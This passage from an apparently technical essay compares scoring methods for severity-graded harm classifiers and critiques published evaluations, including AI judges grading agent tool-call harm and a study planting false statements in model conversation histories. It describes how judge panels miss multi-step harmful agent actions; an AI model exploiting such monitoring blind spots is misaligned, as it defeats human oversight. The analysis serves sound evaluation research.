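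The imbalance requirement is weak because it specifies which errors should lower the score more, but not by how much. Kappa meets it even though, in the running example, labelling one serious item as minor lowers a perfect kappa only about 0.5% more than labelling one safe item as minor.

Amigó and colleagues also tested how well each measure agrees with simultaneous improvements in accuracy, rank correlation and mutual information (how much the labels reveal about the reference labels). On simulated data with 11 levels, the correlation was 0.91 for the closeness measure, 0.89 for mean squared error, 0.81 for kappa and 0.74 for class-averaged error. On six real collections of sentiment and reputation labels, the closeness measure came first in four and was within 0.01 of the best in the other two. These results show that it is a good compromise between accuracy, rank correlation and mutual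 information. None of those three accounts for the consequences of an error, so the results can't show whether six to one is a sensible weight for a missed severe item.

### Two measures that reward "safe"

Jaime Cardoso and Ricardo Sousa proposed the ordinal classification index in 2011. It looks for a path through the contingency table from the safe/safe cell to the severe/severe cell, moving only right, down or diagonally. No two items on such a path are in opposite orders according to the reference and predicted labels. If $D$ is the total number of levels by which the labels are off, the index in its simplest form is

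$$\min_{\text{paths}}\left[\,1 - \frac{\text{items on the path}}{N + D} + \beta \times (\text{levels off along the path})\right]$$

A score of zero is perfect, and the evaluator chooses $\beta$. With $\beta = 0$, A gets 0.093, B gets 0.176, and the classifier that always answers "safe" gets 0.130. For any larger $\beta$, A still ranks first, "always safe" second and B last. Amigó and colleagues list the index as ordinally invariant in their table but say in their text that it is not. The text is right, because the formula counts levels. They add that the index can violate monotonicity.

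A more recent proposal is supposed to handle rare classes. Binotto and Delgado (2025), in *Adapting performance metrics for ordinal classification to interval scale*, take up an existing measure called total misclassification cost, in which labelling an item of level $j$ as level $i$ costs

$$|i-j|\;\frac{N-n_j}{n_i}$$

They divide the total by its largest possible value, so that scores run from 0 to 1. The penalty is high when either level is rare, which seems unreasonable for severity. In the running example, the penalty is 30 for labelling a safe item severe and 33 for labelling a severe item serious, but only 3.3 for labelling a severe item safe, because "safe" is so common. After rescaling, A scores 0.016, B scores 0.053 and the classifier that always answers "safe" scores 0.004, the best of the three.

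They mainly discuss scales whose levels are ranges of a measured quantity, such as height or income. For these scales, they replace the gap between levels with the distance between ranges, and the number of items with the number per unit of length. An evaluator could do this if severity meant, say, money lost. But the top range is often open-ended, and they give it the length that makes the measure most sensitive to differences between classifiers. In their worked example with three equally common ranges, two of length 1, the open-ended range gets a length of 0.71. They acknowledge that this length acts as a cost for errors involving the top range. On a severity scale, a length of 0.71 would make the range containing the worst disasters the shortest.

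### Stating what each error costs

To compute expected cost, the evaluator explicitly sets a cost $c_{ij}$ for labelling an item of level $i$ as level $j$, multiplies each cost by the number of such items, and divides the sum by $N$. A simple version assigns a cost of 1 to each level of over-calling and $c$ to each level of under-calling. Across the 1,000 items, the total cost is then $40c + 30$ for A and $14c + 143$ for B. The two are equal when $26c = 113$, so B is better when $c$ exceeds about 4.3.

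The same calculation works at each boundary between levels:

| Boundary | A: under / over | B: under / over | B is cheaper once $c$ exceeds | Ratio set by the Gerrity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / minor | 18 / 20 | 7 / 80 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Minor / serious | 12 / 10 | 5 / 44 | 4.9 | 24 |
| Serious / severe | 10 / 0 | 2 / 19 | 2.4 | 99 |
| All | 40 / 30 | 14 / 143 | 4.3 | |

B has the higher Gerrity score because the score's ratios exceed the break-even point at all three boundaries. An operator who thinks understating harm by one level is ten times as bad as overstating it by one level would also choose B, since B's cost is 283 and A's is 430. But if the operator thinks it is only twice as bad, A's cost is 110 and B's is 171, so the classifier with the higher Gerrity score is the wrong choice.

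Putting the same ratio into weighted kappa gives a slightly different result. At four to one, linear weighted kappa already ranks B first, even though B's cost is 199 and A's is 190, because it compares B with a guesser that has a higher cost than the guesser it uses for A.

### Fixed-risk scores for warnings

Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology developed stated costs into a family of scores for tiered warnings, called FIRM (fixed risk multicategory). The designer of the warning service chooses a weight $w_k$ for each boundary and one number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The penalty is $\alpha w_k$ for an under-call across boundary $k$ and $(1-\alpha) w_k$ for an over-call, and an error that crosses several boundaries receives the sum of their penalties. The ratio of the under-call penalty to the over-call penalty is therefore $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ at every boundary,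 and the weights set how much each boundary matters. With equal weights, FIRM gives the same break-even point as before, at $\alpha \approx 0.81$.

The costs can come from a user's choice between paying $C$ for protection and risking a larger loss $L$. A false alarm wastes $C$. A miss costs the user $L$ instead of the $C$ they would have spent after a correct warning, so its penalty is $L - C$. These are the FIRM penalties with $w = L$ and $\alpha = 1 - C/L$.

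The best label under FIRM is the highest level for which the probability of that level or worse exceeds $1-\alpha$. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, this threshold is about 9%. The item with a 12% chance of being harmful, a 5% chance of being serious or worse and a 1.5% chance of being severe should then be labelled "minor", whatever else is in the test set.

Taggart and colleagues compared automated and official rain forecasts for New South Wales, using $\alpha = 0.75$ and giving the upper of two boundaries four times the weight of the lower. The two forecasts scored nearly the same, but misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty and 49% of the official one's. An evaluator can split any stated-cost score this way.

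According to *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024), the Bureau instead specified for heatwaves that misses and false alarms in its district forecasts should count equally, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. With equal boundary weights, FIRM would then be half the mean absolute error, and A would rank ahead.

When the cost of errors at each boundary is hard to estimate, Taggart and colleagues suggest weighting a boundary by one divided by the share of cases above it over a fixed reference period. In the running example, the weights would be 1, 2.5 and 10, and B would have the lower expected cost once $c$ exceeded 3.1. Boundaries with fewer cases above them then count for more, but the user must still choose the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. For a public warning service, Taggart and colleagues advise against using a different $\alpha$ for each boundary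 and prefer splitting the service into separate warnings. A moderation team that blocks at one level and alerts staff at another may well need different ratios, which expected cost allows.

### Severity weights in a medical benchmark

Some evaluations of AI systems already use stated weights. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of medical advice built from 100 cases that doctors had referred to specialists, plus 1,000 variants. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for the harm of taking a wrong action or leaving out a right one. The main score is an F1 in which mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24.

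The researchers chose these weights with a grid search. They ranked the models under each candidate set of weights and compared the result with the rankings from neighbouring sets using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. They then chose the lowest weights at which the correlation reached 0.95, so slightly different weights would probably give a similar leaderboard. But the search gives no reason to think that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. A ranking may also become stable because the severe weight is so large that the other errors hardly affect it.

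Wu and colleagues call the attribution of severe harm "inherently noisy". Because severe harm has such a high weight, they count an action as severe only if all three raters do, and otherwise move it down a level. They also report the share of cases with potential for severe harm, which doesn't depend on the weights and ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across individual models.

Heavy severity weights don't by themselves favour a classifier that catches severe cases. If safe, minor, serious and severe have the values 0, 1, 8 and 24, and under-calling and over-calling are weighted equally, A's total cost is 352 and B's is 766. The weights also increase the cost of B's false alarms at the severe level. B has the lower total only when under-calling is weighted more than 3.2 times as heavily as over-calling.

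### Are stated costs arbitrary?

Nobody can prove that a missed severe item is as bad as fifty false alarms rather than twenty. Different operators will choose different ratios, and a developer could choose one after seeing the results. Amigó and colleagues would also object that any numerical distance between levels assumes more than an ordinal scale provides.

Scores are also hard to compare between studies. Two evaluators with different costs get numbers in different units, and even the same costs give different totals when one test set contains more borderline items. Taggart and colleagues warn that the FIRM score isn't normalised, and show that a forecasting system's average score is low when $\alpha$ is small, because false alarms are then rare and misses carry small penalties.

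The usual reply is that other scores contain costs as well. Taggart and Loveday argue that if nobody tells forecasters how to turn probabilities into a category, the choice of score does so in effect. The prices below come from applying each measure to the same 1,000 items:

| Measure | Cost of severe as safe, relative to safe as severe |
|---|---|
| Total misclassification cost | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 1 |
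| Mean absolute error | 1 |
| Closeness measure | 6 |
| Gerrity score | 43 |
| Class-averaged error | 90 |

An evaluator who picks one of these scores to avoid a contestable judgment still weights one kind of error against another, at a ratio somewhere between 1/9 and 90. This is a convincing reply to the objection that stated costs are arbitrary, but it doesn't address the objection that they make results hard to compare. A fixed formula prevents developers from choosing a ratio that suits their own classifier, although they can still choose the formula.

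Fixing the costs before the test and publishing the contingency table would answer most of the complaint, since readers could then apply their own costs. An evaluator can also turn the cost into a skill score by dividing it by the cost of the best constant answer and subtracting the result from 1. With a ratio of ten to one, the best constant answer is "minor", at a cost of 1,400, and the skill scores are 0.69 for A and 0.80 for B.

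People who disagree about costs may still prefer the same classifier. If the ratio of the cost of under-calling to the cost of over-calling is the same at every boundary, B has the lower cost when that ratio is above 5.5 and A has the lower cost when it is below 2.4, however the boundaries are weighted. The weights affect the choice only when the ratio is between 2.4 and 5.5.

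## Reference labels that people dispute

For every score so far, we have assumed that the reference label is correct. Weather forecasters can check a rain forecast against a gauge, but no instrument measures how harmful a chatbot's answer is, so the reference is usually somebody's opinion.

### How far people disagree

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists grade 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then graded every answer alone on eight five-point scales. For the severity of potential harm, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.001, no better than chance. This is partly due to skew, since one psychiatrist's severity grades averaged 4.73 out of 5 and left little variation to agree about. The direction of the scale is also unclear,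 because the paper describes 5 as the best grade in one place and as the most harmful in another.

The disagreement came from different standards, though, not carelessness. One scale measured how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2, and explained in an interview that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another gave 3s, 4s and 5s, and was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average grade steadier, but that average would still depend on how many of them held each view.

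People can also agree on the order of severity but put the boundaries in different places. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) had four annotators with experience of disability grade 175 prompts, and alpha was between 0.43 and 0.56 on three severity scales. On a five-point scale of harmfulness, the annotators' median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.99). A classifier that copied the most lenient annotator perfectly would seem to consistently underrate harm if an evaluator scored it against the strictest one. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), annotators disagreed most often over whether an answer was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful, and Cicchetti's weights double the penalty at that step from absence to presence.

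The wording of the question can also affect the labels. For *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues asked 637 people how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful others would find them. The ratings for others were consistently higher. If a rubric doesn't specify whose reaction counts, each annotator has to decide, and that choice can change the label.

Published agreement figures vary widely. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that helps developers foresee harms from their AI applications. Seven people rated the harms that the developers had listed, with three people rating each harm. The average weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.09 for severity. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) reports quadratic kappas of 0.57 to 0.71 between people who graded how badly a chatbot gave in to a user's pressure. The two tasks are too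 different for the higher figures to count as progress. The Farsight raters said how strongly they agreed that an imagined harm would severely affect somebody. The FIGS scale defines each of its four levels; level 2, for example, is a failure that could be removed by fixing one clause. Clearer definitions probably account for some of the difference in agreement.

### Agreement and accuracy

Cohen's kappa, weighted kappa, Scott's pi, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 measure agreement between raters who may all be wrong. The Peirce, Gerrity and SEEPS scores, and stated-cost scores such as FIRM, measure accuracy by comparing a prediction with a reference that the evaluator treats as correct. The Heidke score has the same formula as Cohen's kappa and belongs to both groups.

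Whether an accuracy measure or a symmetric agreement measure is appropriate depends on what gives the reference label its authority. If trained reviewers apply a company's written policy, the policy defines "severe" and the reviewers' slips are errors in an otherwise valid reference, so an accuracy measure makes sense. The same is true if a fixed rule assigns the label, except that whoever wrote the rule made the judgment. If the label is one crowd worker's impression, the classifier may well be right when the two differ. A symmetric agreement measure is then more suitable because it doesn't assume the label is correct. The Gerrity score can still be computed, but it could penalize the classifier 45 points for contradicting one person.

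High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. *Counting on Consensus* points out that it can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines. For example, in *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments. On the question about violence, alpha between the language models was 0.758. But when Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a statistical model of how raters move from one answer to the next, the steps between the five answers came out in the wrong order. Under that model, at least one middle answer is never the most likely choice, however hateful the comment, so the scale didn't work as five levels despite the high agreement.

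### How rater groups use a safety scale

A single agreement figure can't show whether raters disagree about what is harmful or only use the rating scale differently. In the Google study *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two, using two public datasets in which people rated harm from 0 to 4. One contains AI-generated images, rated by people from 30 combinations of gender, ethnicity and age. The other contains 107,620 online comments, whose raters the researchers grouped by age, sexuality and how important religion is in their lives.

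Their method needs a yes/no reference for each item. For the images, they used the verdicts of trained raters who followed guidelines. For both datasets, they also used the scores of everyone in the crowd outside the group under study, split at each boundary from 1 to 4. They then calculated two measures of what they call responsiveness to severity.

Monotonic precision area measures whether each higher score signals more harm. Let $\text{Prec}(s)$ be the share of items with score $s$ that the reference calls unsafe. The measure is proportional to

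$$\sum_{s}\sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\Bigl(\text{Prec}(s) - \max_{j\le i}\text{Prec}(j)\Bigr)$$

so it grows when a score has a higher unsafe share than all the scores below it, and shrinks when it has a lower one. Weighted recall area measures whether the rater separates unsafe items from safe ones:

$$\sum_s P(S<s \mid \text{safe})\,P(S=s \mid \text{unsafe})$$

This is the probability that a random unsafe item gets a higher score than a random safe one.

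With the trained raters as the reference, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest precision areas, but their recall areas were comparable to other groups'. They told safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups did, but their middle scores matched the guidelines less closely. For East Asian raters, the share of unsafe images didn't rise consistently between scores 1 and 3. The Black groups were lowest on both measures when the crowd was the reference, but not when the trained raters were. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines covered harms to marginalised groups that the crowd as a whole saw differently. Among the raters of online comments, groups for whom religion was important had lower precision areas, and 18- to 24-year-olds had the highest combined scores.

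The most useful result here is that the same ratings look responsive or unresponsive depending on whose judgment the evaluator treats as correct. Mishra and colleagues say that nobody should use the measures to exclude groups, but they suggest selecting the most responsive raters within each group. That seems risky, because those are the members whose views are closest to the reference. Precision area also has an odd maximum. A rater gets a perfect 1 if every item they score 0, 1 or 2 is safe and every item they score 3 or 4 is unsafe, although the five levels then carry no more information than two. If the unsafe share instead rises evenly from 0 at score 0 to 1 at score 4, the result is 0.83.

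### Nine wrong labels in a thousand

Even rare mistakes in the reference labels can prevent a classifier from getting a perfect score. Suppose the annotators in the running example mislabel 1% of the safe items, nine in all, as severe and label everything else correctly. The test set now has 19 "severe" labels, and 9 of them (47%) are wrong, although the annotators labeled 99.1% of all items correctly.

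The next table shows how this affects a perfect classifier and classifiers A and B, assuming that A and B grade the nine items as they grade other safe items.

| Score | Perfect, noisy labels | A, true labels | A, noisy labels | B, true labels | B, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.991 | 0.940 | 0.931 | 0.888 | 0.880 |
| Kappa | 0.953 | 0.679 | 0.647 | 0.549 | 0.530 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.857 | 0.797 | 0.672 | 0.635 | 0.573 |
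| Gerrity | 0.753 | 0.496 | 0.431 | 0.817 | 0.618 |

The perfect classifier loses 0.05 on kappa and 0.25 on the Gerrity score, which puts its Gerrity score below the one B got with true labels. It never flags an item that the reference calls safe, so its Peirce score at each boundary is the share of reference labels above that boundary that are correct. Those shares are 100/109, 40/49 and 10/19, which average 0.753. The Gerrity score gives the ten severe items the most weight, so it is also the most sensitive to mistakes about which items are severe. A and B keep their order on every score, but B's lead on the Gerrity score shrinks from 0.32 to 0.19. If only one item in a thousand were severe, the same error rate would make about 90% of the "severe" labels wrong.

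Mistakes in the other direction, where annotators label severe items safe, barely lower a perfect classifier's score. If the annotators label five of the ten severe items safe and make no other errors, a perfect classifier still gets a Gerrity score of 0.995, while a classifier that misses the same five items gets 1.

Evaluators rarely know the annotators' error rate, but they can measure how often two annotators agree. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) proposed simulating raters to estimate the best score a system could believably reach at a given level of agreement. As a rough rule, if two raters are equally good and make their errors independently, the correlation between them is about the square of each one's correlation with the truth. For example, two annotators who each make the 1% mistake have a quadratic kappa of 0.75 with each other,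 while a perfect classifier has 0.86 with either. By the same rule, the FIGS figures of 0.57 to 0.71 would cap a perfect classifier at roughly 0.75 to 0.84 against a single rater. The rule fails when raters share a bias, because they agree with each other more than their correlation with the truth would predict.

### Comparing the classifier with another person

One common remedy is to compare the classifier's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) does this for a model that judged images, though not for harm. Pairs of human annotators had an average quadratic kappa of 0.531, and the judge's kappa with each annotator was between 0.532 and 0.581. The paper concludes that replacing the judge with a fifth human wouldn't make the measurement more reliable. The judge reached 0.729 against the majority label of all four annotators,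 but comparing that with 0.531 would favor the judge, because a majority label from four people is steadier than one person's label.

Human agreement isn't an upper limit, since the perfect classifier scores 0.86 while the annotators score 0.75 with each other. Reaching that limit also doesn't prove that a classifier can detect severe items. If the annotators mislabel 3% of the safe items as severe instead of 1%, their quadratic kappa with each other drops to 0.49. Classifier A, which never uses the label "severe", then has 0.51 with either of them and appears to match human performance.

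A model's measured agreement with humans also depends on which humans are chosen. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared how experts, students and three language models ranked answers by harmfulness, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. Experts and students scored 0.66 with each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.67 with the students, about the same as the experts did, but only 0.57 with the experts. The models scored 0.68 to 0.78 with one another, but on the full set of answers they rated fewer harmful than the students did, so a panel of such models could agree closely and still underrate harm.

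### Keeping every rating

An evaluator can also keep all the ratings instead of reducing them to one label. If three of five annotators call an item safe and two call it minor, the item adds 0.6 to the "safe" row of the contingency table and 0.4 to the "minor" row. This preserves minority views that a majority vote would erase, but also careless mistakes. With the 1% error rate, the perfect classifier's Gerrity score stays at about 0.753 under fractional counts, however many annotators there are. A majority vote among three annotators who err independently would cut the nine false severe labels to about 0.3 on average. Fractional counts are therefore better than voting when annotators have lasting differences of opinion, but worse when they make careless mistakes. An evaluator often can't tell from a single round of ratings which of the two caused a disagreement.

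If each annotator had to pick one answer, even the full distribution leaves out any other answers they found reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a rater may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable, and that people and models may settle such cases differently. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge they selected by the usual comparison with single labels performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers. Evaluators can ask raters to mark every level they consider reasonable, but still have to decide how many raters must call an item severe before the operator acts on it.

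### Checking only the rare levels

Reviewing only the "severe" labels takes little work. In the running example, a reviewer who checked 19 items could remove all nine mistakes and restore the perfect classifier's score to 1. But that reviewer would never see a severe item that the annotators had labeled safe. If there were five such items among 905 safe labels, a random check of 100 safe labels would have a 56% chance of missing all five.

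Many projects instead send only disputed items to another person, who can decide much of the result. Two annotators for *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful AI-generated images, agreed on 96.0% of the images, with an alpha of 0.562. A third annotator settled the rest and labelled 66.2% of them hateful. These figures imply that about half of all the hateful labels came from disputed images. Kim and colleagues had a fifth rater settle 143 disputes over chatbot answers to the disability prompts. The share of harmful answers was 17.5% among the undisputed answers and 23.6% overall, and 57 of the 124 harmful labels came from the fifth rater. Discarding disputed items would avoid this dependence on one person, but it would also remove nearly half the harmful cases, and probably the harder ones.

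*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to a rare label. Annotators agreed on whether a post was a scam for more than 97% of posts, but their average kappa across languages was only 0.25. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis with three definitions of a scam, ranging from a post that one annotator flagged to a post that all three flagged. An evaluator can do the same with "severe" and recalculate each classifier's score under every definition. If the same classifier scores highest each time, the annotators' dispute doesn't affect which classifier to choose.

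## What published severity evaluations report and what they hide

Published evaluations of severity graders usually lead with one agreement figure. Some also report counts, average errors or lists of corrections, which readers can use to work out what the agreement figure leaves out.

### Three judges on a seven-level scale

In July 2026, researchers published a scale for grading what an AI agent did during a task, based on the record of its tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Level 0 means the agent did nothing harmful. At level 1 a defence blocked the harmful action, at level 2 the action went through but was reversible, and at level 3 it was irreversible. At level 4 the action reached an outside party, and at level 5 it gave another party lasting access. Level 6 is for chains of actions in which a later step makes an earlier one worse.

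A fixed rule computed the reference label from the record. Three language models then graded 188 episodes, half of them harmless by construction, from a plain list of the same tool calls:

| Judge | Quadratic kappa | Exact match | Bias in levels | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.97 | 97% | +0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 90% | +0.20 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.88 | 86% | +0.30 | 0.35 |

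All three judges scored above 0.8, which the researchers take as the usual threshold for excellent agreement. But every judge graded every level 6 episode as level 4.

Both results can be true because level 6 is so rare in the test set. The published counts add up to 94 harmful episodes, half of 188, with none at levels 1 or 2, 11 at level 3, 79 at level 4, one at level 5 and three at level 6.

The published figures for Gemini 3.5 Flash almost completely determine its errors. They fit six errors: three level 6 episodes graded 4, two harmless episodes graded 4, and one other episode graded a level too low. These errors total 45 squared penalty points, 12 of them from the three level 6 episodes, and give the published quadratic kappa of 0.97. Random grading with the same label totals would give about 1,480 points, because half the episodes are at level 0 and most of the rest are at level 4,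 so a random label is often four levels off. If Gemini had graded all three top-level episodes correctly, its kappa would have risen from 0.970 to 0.978.

A grader that gave every harmless episode a 0 and every harmful episode a 4, ignoring the rest of the scale, would get a quadratic kappa of 0.98, higher than any of the three judges got.

The counts are detailed enough to estimate a Gerrity score for Gemini, but the score depends on whether the empty levels are included. The lowest three boundaries all separate the same 94 harmless episodes from the 94 harmful ones, so a score over all six boundaries counts that split three times. Dropping the empty levels leaves four boundaries and counts the split once. The ranges below reflect uncertainty about Gemini's sixth error.

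| Grader | Exact match | Quadratic kappa | Gerrity, six boundaries | Gerrity, four boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | 0.97 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.49–0.55 |
| Uses only levels 0 and 4 | 92% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

A judge that grades all three level 6 episodes as 4 cannot score above 0.71 over six boundaries, however well it grades the other episodes. The Gerrity score therefore reflects the failure that quadratic kappa misses. But it is also sensitive to small changes. Grading just one of the three episodes correctly would have added almost 0.10, and the choice of how to handle empty levels changes Gemini's score by about 0.15.

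Three episodes are also too few to show much about the judges. A judge that recognised 70% of such chains would still miss all three about 3% of the time. Chance seems a less likely explanation when three separately developed models all miss the same episodes, but the wording of the task may have contributed. The judges' instructions asked for the single worst outcome, while level 6 depends on two steps taken together.

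Agreement among the judges did not reveal the problem. Their ordinal Krippendorff's alpha was 0.91, and they all assigned the same wrong level to each of the three top-level episodes. An evaluator without the fixed rule would have counted those episodes as evidence that the panel was reliable.

The half-and-half mix also raises the judges' agreement scores. If 99% of episodes in real use were harmless and Gemini kept the same error rates at each level, its quadratic kappa would fall to about 0.47, because false alarms on harmless episodes would make up nearly all of the penalty. This projection is rough because it is based on two false alarms, and Mohl and colleagues' work on transcript scanners showed how much error rates can shift between collections. But it is a reason to doubt the researchers' suggestion that executed actions are easier to grade than text, since part of the high agreement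 comes from a test set with two large, distant clusters.

The researchers deserve credit for reporting the miss. They printed the judges' confusion matrices and concluded that an evaluator still needs the fixed rule to detect chains. Their main argument depends on that rule. They compared the severity scale with the usual yes/no measure of whether an agent was compromised, using 50 episodes with one defence switched on and 50 without it. With the defence on, the share of episodes marked compromised was 40% rather than 48%, but the number at the top two severity levels was three rather than one. That difference is too small to show that the defence made the remaining failures worse. But a yes/no measure could never show such a change, and these judges would mostly have missed it. If every level 6 episode had been moved to level 4, the number at the top two levels would have gone from zero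 to at most one, ignoring false alarms.

### A middle level that the reviewer mostly rejected

The agent study's problem was at the top of its scale, where a safety team would probably look first. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026) found a problem in the middle of theirs. They tested whether language models adopt a false statement planted in the conversation history. For each answer, they recorded whether the model did so and separately graded how far its reasoning collapsed, from 1 (the model keeps to the truth) to 5 (it invents new justifications for the falsehood).

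To check the scoring, a human reviewed 120 answers that an automated labeller had already graded. Kappa for the five grades was 0.801 unweighted, 0.92 with linear weights (the figure given in the abstract) and 0.97 with quadratic weights.

The reviewer changed only 16 of the 120 grades, but 15 of those were 4s. The labeller had used that grade 19 times:

| Reviewer's decision on the 19 answers graded 4 | Answers |
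|---|---|
| Raised to 5 | 8 |
| Kept at 4 | 4 |
| Lowered to 3 | 6 |
| Lowered to 2 | 1 |

About one in five answers graded 4 therefore deserved that grade. These errors do little to lower weighted kappa because 14 of the 15 are only one level off and most of the other answers sit at the two ends of the scale, where the labeller and the reviewer nearly always agreed. Giovanny and colleagues write in an appendix that agreement at the extremes inflates kappa, and that their check supports the scale's ability to separate extreme collapse from the rest, but not to distinguish all five levels.

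Switching to the Gerrity score wouldn't have exposed the problem. One table that fits the list of corrections and all three published kappas has a Gerrity score of 0.92. The reviewer placed only four answers at level 4, and the labeller graded all four correctly, so its recall there was perfect. The problem was its precision. The Gerrity score is based on how the items at each reference level were labelled, but a moderator sees only the label and needs to know how far to trust it. If a 4 triggered an alert, 7 of the 19 alerts at that grade would have been for answers that the reviewer placed at 3 or lower.

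The real disagreement may be larger than the corrections suggest. The reviewer was told to judge each answer independently, but saw the machine labeller's grades first and knew which model had written each answer. On the yes/no track the reviewer changed nothing, which gives a kappa of 1.000. Giovanny and colleagues call this a possible ceiling effect and acknowledge that the reviewer may have deferred to the labeller.

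They also report that the corrections moved group means by less than 0.05. If the groups are the three tested models, with 40 answers each, that can't be right, because the listed corrections raise Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite's mean by 0.10 and lower GLM-4.5-Air's by 0.075. The two models averaged 2.54 and 1.95 after the falsehood appeared, so the error doesn't affect which of them did worse, but it would matter when comparing models a tenth of a level apart.

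### Severity grades checked as yes or no

Both of these studies compared grades with other grades. Other evaluations use a judge that grades severity but validate it on a simpler question. *MHSafeEval* (2026) has a language model grade the harm in conversations between a client and an AI counsellor from 1 to 5. Two experts marked 100 conversations as harmful or not harmful, and the researchers counted any model grade of 2 or more as harmful. Agreement ranged from 77.9% to 86.8%, and kappa from 0.327 to 0.387.

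The researchers' check can't support their conclusion that the severity rubric captures clinically meaningful distinctions. If the judge had given a 2 to every conversation it graded 2, 3, 4 or 5, agreement and kappa would have been exactly the same. The kappas are low even for the yes/no question. The raw agreement percentages do little to offset this, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues found 84.6% overlap on safety labels alongside a kappa of 0.02.

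The Bengali benchmark in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) shows how much disagreement merging levels can hide. Two people labelled 300 responses on a four-level scale. Their kappa was 0.286 on the four levels and 0.586 after the researchers merged "partial" and "harmful" into "unsafe". The researchers attribute the low figure to the boundary between partial and harmful. That may be right, but a single four-level kappa can't show which boundary caused the disagreement. The yes/no kappa can't either, because it also merges the two lower levels.

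The paper validates its judge, a Claude model, only on the yes/no version, where the judge's kappa was 0.666 with one human rater and 0.557 with the other. Only the first figure passes the paper's threshold of 0.65. The paper cites Landis and Koch for that threshold, but 0.65 isn't a boundary on their scale. Nobody compared the judge's four levels with either rater's, so its grades of "partial" and "harmful" are untested.

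Qwen3Guard has three levels, but the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives its accuracy as an F1 score on yes/no benchmarks, so the middle level, "controversial", has to count as either unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The model's reported average on one multilingual benchmark uses whichever mode scored higher in each part. An operator has to pick a mode before seeing the labels, so no operator can count on that average. Offering two modes is reasonable because benchmarks follow stricter or looser policies and one threshold can't suit them all. But a separate average for each mode would have described the performance of a classifier that a customer could install.

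All of these conversions discard information about severity, as the running example shows. If "minor" and above counts as harmful, A's F1 is 0.81 and B's is 0.68. A's F1 would still be 0.81 if A graded all the items it flags as harmful "minor", or all of them "severe". The score therefore doesn't show that A never uses its top level.

### Leaderboards for guard models

Leaderboards tend to reduce every guard model's output to "safe" or "unsafe". Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with NVIDIA, ranks models by average F1 on three collections totaling 7,232 prompts. The evaluators converted every model's output to safe or unsafe, including Qwen3Guard's.

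F1 has no fixed value for a classifier that ignores the items. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, the largest of the three collections, are toxic, and 200 of the 450 prompts in XSTest are unsafe. A model that flagged everything would get an F1 of about 0.13 on ToxicChat and 0.62 on XSTest. Artificial Analysis gives the three collections equal weight so that ToxicChat doesn't dominate the average, but the three F1 scores it averages are on different scales. It also publishes each model's recall and specificity, and advises readers to choose between them according to which error matters more. Readers can add these two figures and subtract 1 to get the two-class Peirce score.

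*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, ranks models by macro-F1 and then describes what the ranking hides. Of the five main models, Gemma-2-9B came first with 0.824, and Llama-3.1-8B came last with 0.443 because it flagged almost everything. GPT-5.4-mini had a competitive score but left nearly a fifth of the harmful content unflagged. An operator could not learn about either problem from a single F1 score, and in a graded system the operator would also need to know how severe the missed content was.

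OpenAI's own figures for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that label content according to a policy supplied by the operator, are also for yes/no labels. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the larger model an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data and 79.3% on ToxicChat. Its accuracy was 46.3% on an internal test with several policies at once, where an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference label for every policy. With ten policies, a classifier that was right 92.6% of the time on each one, independently, would score about the same. This measure treats a wrong label on one policy the same as wrong labels on all of them, and it doesn't separate missed violations from false alarms.

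### Choosing weights and setting pass marks

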